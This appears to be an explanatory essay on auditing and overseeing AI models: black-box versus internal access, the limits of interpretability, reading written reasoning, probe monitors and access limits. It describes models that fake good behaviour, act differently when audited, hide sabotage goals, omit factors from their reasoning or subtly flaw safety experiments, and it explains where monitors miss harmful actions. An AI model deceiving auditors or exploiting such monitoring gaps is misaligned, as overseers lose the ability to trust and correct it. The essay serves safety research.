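Outside auditors have usually had less access to a model than its developer has. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) write that, as far as the public knew, voluntary external audits of leading private models had mainly examined inputs and outputs. They want auditors to have access to the model's weights and internal activity, the ability to train it further, and access to the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

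Auditors can do much of this work without understanding the model's internals. If they have the weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input would do most to produce a bad output. This can reveal apparently nonsensical strings that make a model misbehave and that a person writing prompts would almost certainly never try. Auditors can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. In both cases, they use the internals to design a better test, then judge the model by its behaviour.

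Casper and colleagues also see a role for understanding, because a limited number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, she can only collect more cases in which it did not. She would have stronger evidence that the model will not treat liberals and conservatives differently if a classifier could not tell from the model's internals which of these a user had claimed to be.

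The auditor will rarely get such a clear result. A language model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, and it may do so without pandering. She would then have to find out how the model uses the information, which is much harder than detecting it. If the classifier failed to find the information, it might be a poor classifier.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends audits that use only inputs and outputs. It calls such access the minimum for an informative audit and says this avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Auditors can easily repeat their queries and use the same approach on any type of model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is reasonable for most credit models, but it is false for a model that behaves differently when it detects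 an audit.

Developers worry that giving auditors more access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers, or work in secure rooms at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Anthropic now plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

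### How much interpretability can promise

Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would do much more than a detector and would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In his example of what researchers can already see, someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then combines with "capital" to activate one for Austin.

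That does explain a mechanism, but only for one question. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million could be 3% of the total or less. He still expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

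Amodei also feared that powerful AI systems might arrive before such scans were ready, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But he did not want governments to make the scans compulsory yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred that governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

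In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejects a view he once held, that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He first presented the post as a reply to Amodei, then added a note saying that Amodei had not made such a strong claim.

Nanda agrees that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, and that faking its internal activity seems harder. But he objects that people hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Current interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their findings against. Much of a model may consist of special-case rules that no simple explanation covers. A very capable model might also learn to organise its activity in a way the tools cannot read. Most importantly, researchers who find no sign of deception cannot easily show that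 the model is not deceptive.

One reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda was not convinced that 99.9% would be enough, since many pieces that make sense separately might produce something unexpected together. Running only the understood part would at least avoid having to prove a negative, but it is far beyond what anyone can do now.

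Another reader gave a different reason for looking inside models. Companies work hard to make their chatbots sound friendly, so a commercial model's outputs may reveal less about it than the outputs of models used in research experiments. Behavioural methods that do well in experiments might therefore do worse on real products. This is a good reason to be cautious about AuditBench's results, although its researchers did train their models to keep secrets.

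Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different cases. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing. A monitor that reads a model's internals can therefore be worth adding to one that reads its outputs, even if it is no more accurate.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the team had shifted its focus from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems. The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. Researchers who work this way will also learn which problems require looking inside a model, because they try the alternatives first.

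*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers will then keep whatever beats the simple methods and abandon work that could lead to understanding. Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses two posts by the company Goodfire, which found that single neurons were easier to interpret than researchers had assumed and that most of the neurons had only one identifiable role. It is unclear whether this holds for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

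Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned to more immediate safety work, shortly before the 2027 deadline. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but he says safety work needs interpretability now, partly because developers are losing one of the best substitutes for it.

### Reading what the model writes

That substitute is the model's written reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another AI model can read it. If it is accurate, the reader learns why the model made a decision without examining its internals. Reading it is still a way of understanding the model.

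Reading a model's written reasoning can work very well. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Nanda thinks a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, which gives it a reason to put important information where people can see it.

However, a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that affected its decision, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did when an applicant's race or gender changed its decision. More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that can rely on written reasoning this year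 may have to look inside next year's model to get the same information.

### Watching the model at work

Monitoring a model in use largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, because it examines the model's real work. Developers can also make their tests more realistic. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that replaying real conversations and simulating a model's use gave more accurate measurements of misbehaviour.

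Some monitors read a model's internals, and they can use little enough compute to run all the time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. A probe, which is one such monitor, catches 80 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is 9,999. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, so the company could not shut an agent down at every alarm. But a slower, more thorough monitor has to check only about 10,000 actions instead of a million.

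Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the example, the probe misses 20 harmful actions every day, and these reach the careful monitor only if something else flags them. A company could also send it a random 1% of unflagged actions, but that sample would include at least one of those 20 only about one day in five.

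Monitoring also depends on someone recognising the harm in time. A monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database if it checks the command before the computer carries it out. Monitoring is much less useful if the harm becomes clear only months later.

### Limiting what the model may do

A developer can also make an unsound model less dangerous without knowing it is unsound. An agent that cannot send anything outside the company cannot leak files directly, whatever its aims. One reader of Nanda's post explains that researchers who work on such restrictions usually assume methods for detecting bad intentions will fail, and that they rely mostly on what the AI system cannot do.

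People need to understand a model's abilities and the systems it can reach to set good limits, but they don't need to understand its reasons. An engineer who doesn't realise that an agent can write to a shared folder may leave it a way to send files out. The main drawback of limits is that each one makes the model less useful. If a company requires a person to approve every code change an agent suggests, it loses much of the time the agent would have saved.

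These substitutes are weakest when a model does research whose flaws would be hard to notice. Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, produce training data and help assess new models. An unsound model could design a slightly flawed safety experiment that makes its successor look safer than it is. A monitor might see only ordinary code, and the model's written reasoning might contain nothing unusual. Barring the model from designing experiments would prevent it from doing the job.

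No current method of examining a model's internals has been shown to reliably distinguish a deliberate flaw from an honest mistake. If one could, using it might be required here. Researchers can independently repeat the most important experiments, which would expose many flaws, deliberate or not. If they cannot check the work that way either, the developer has no good basis for trusting the model with it.
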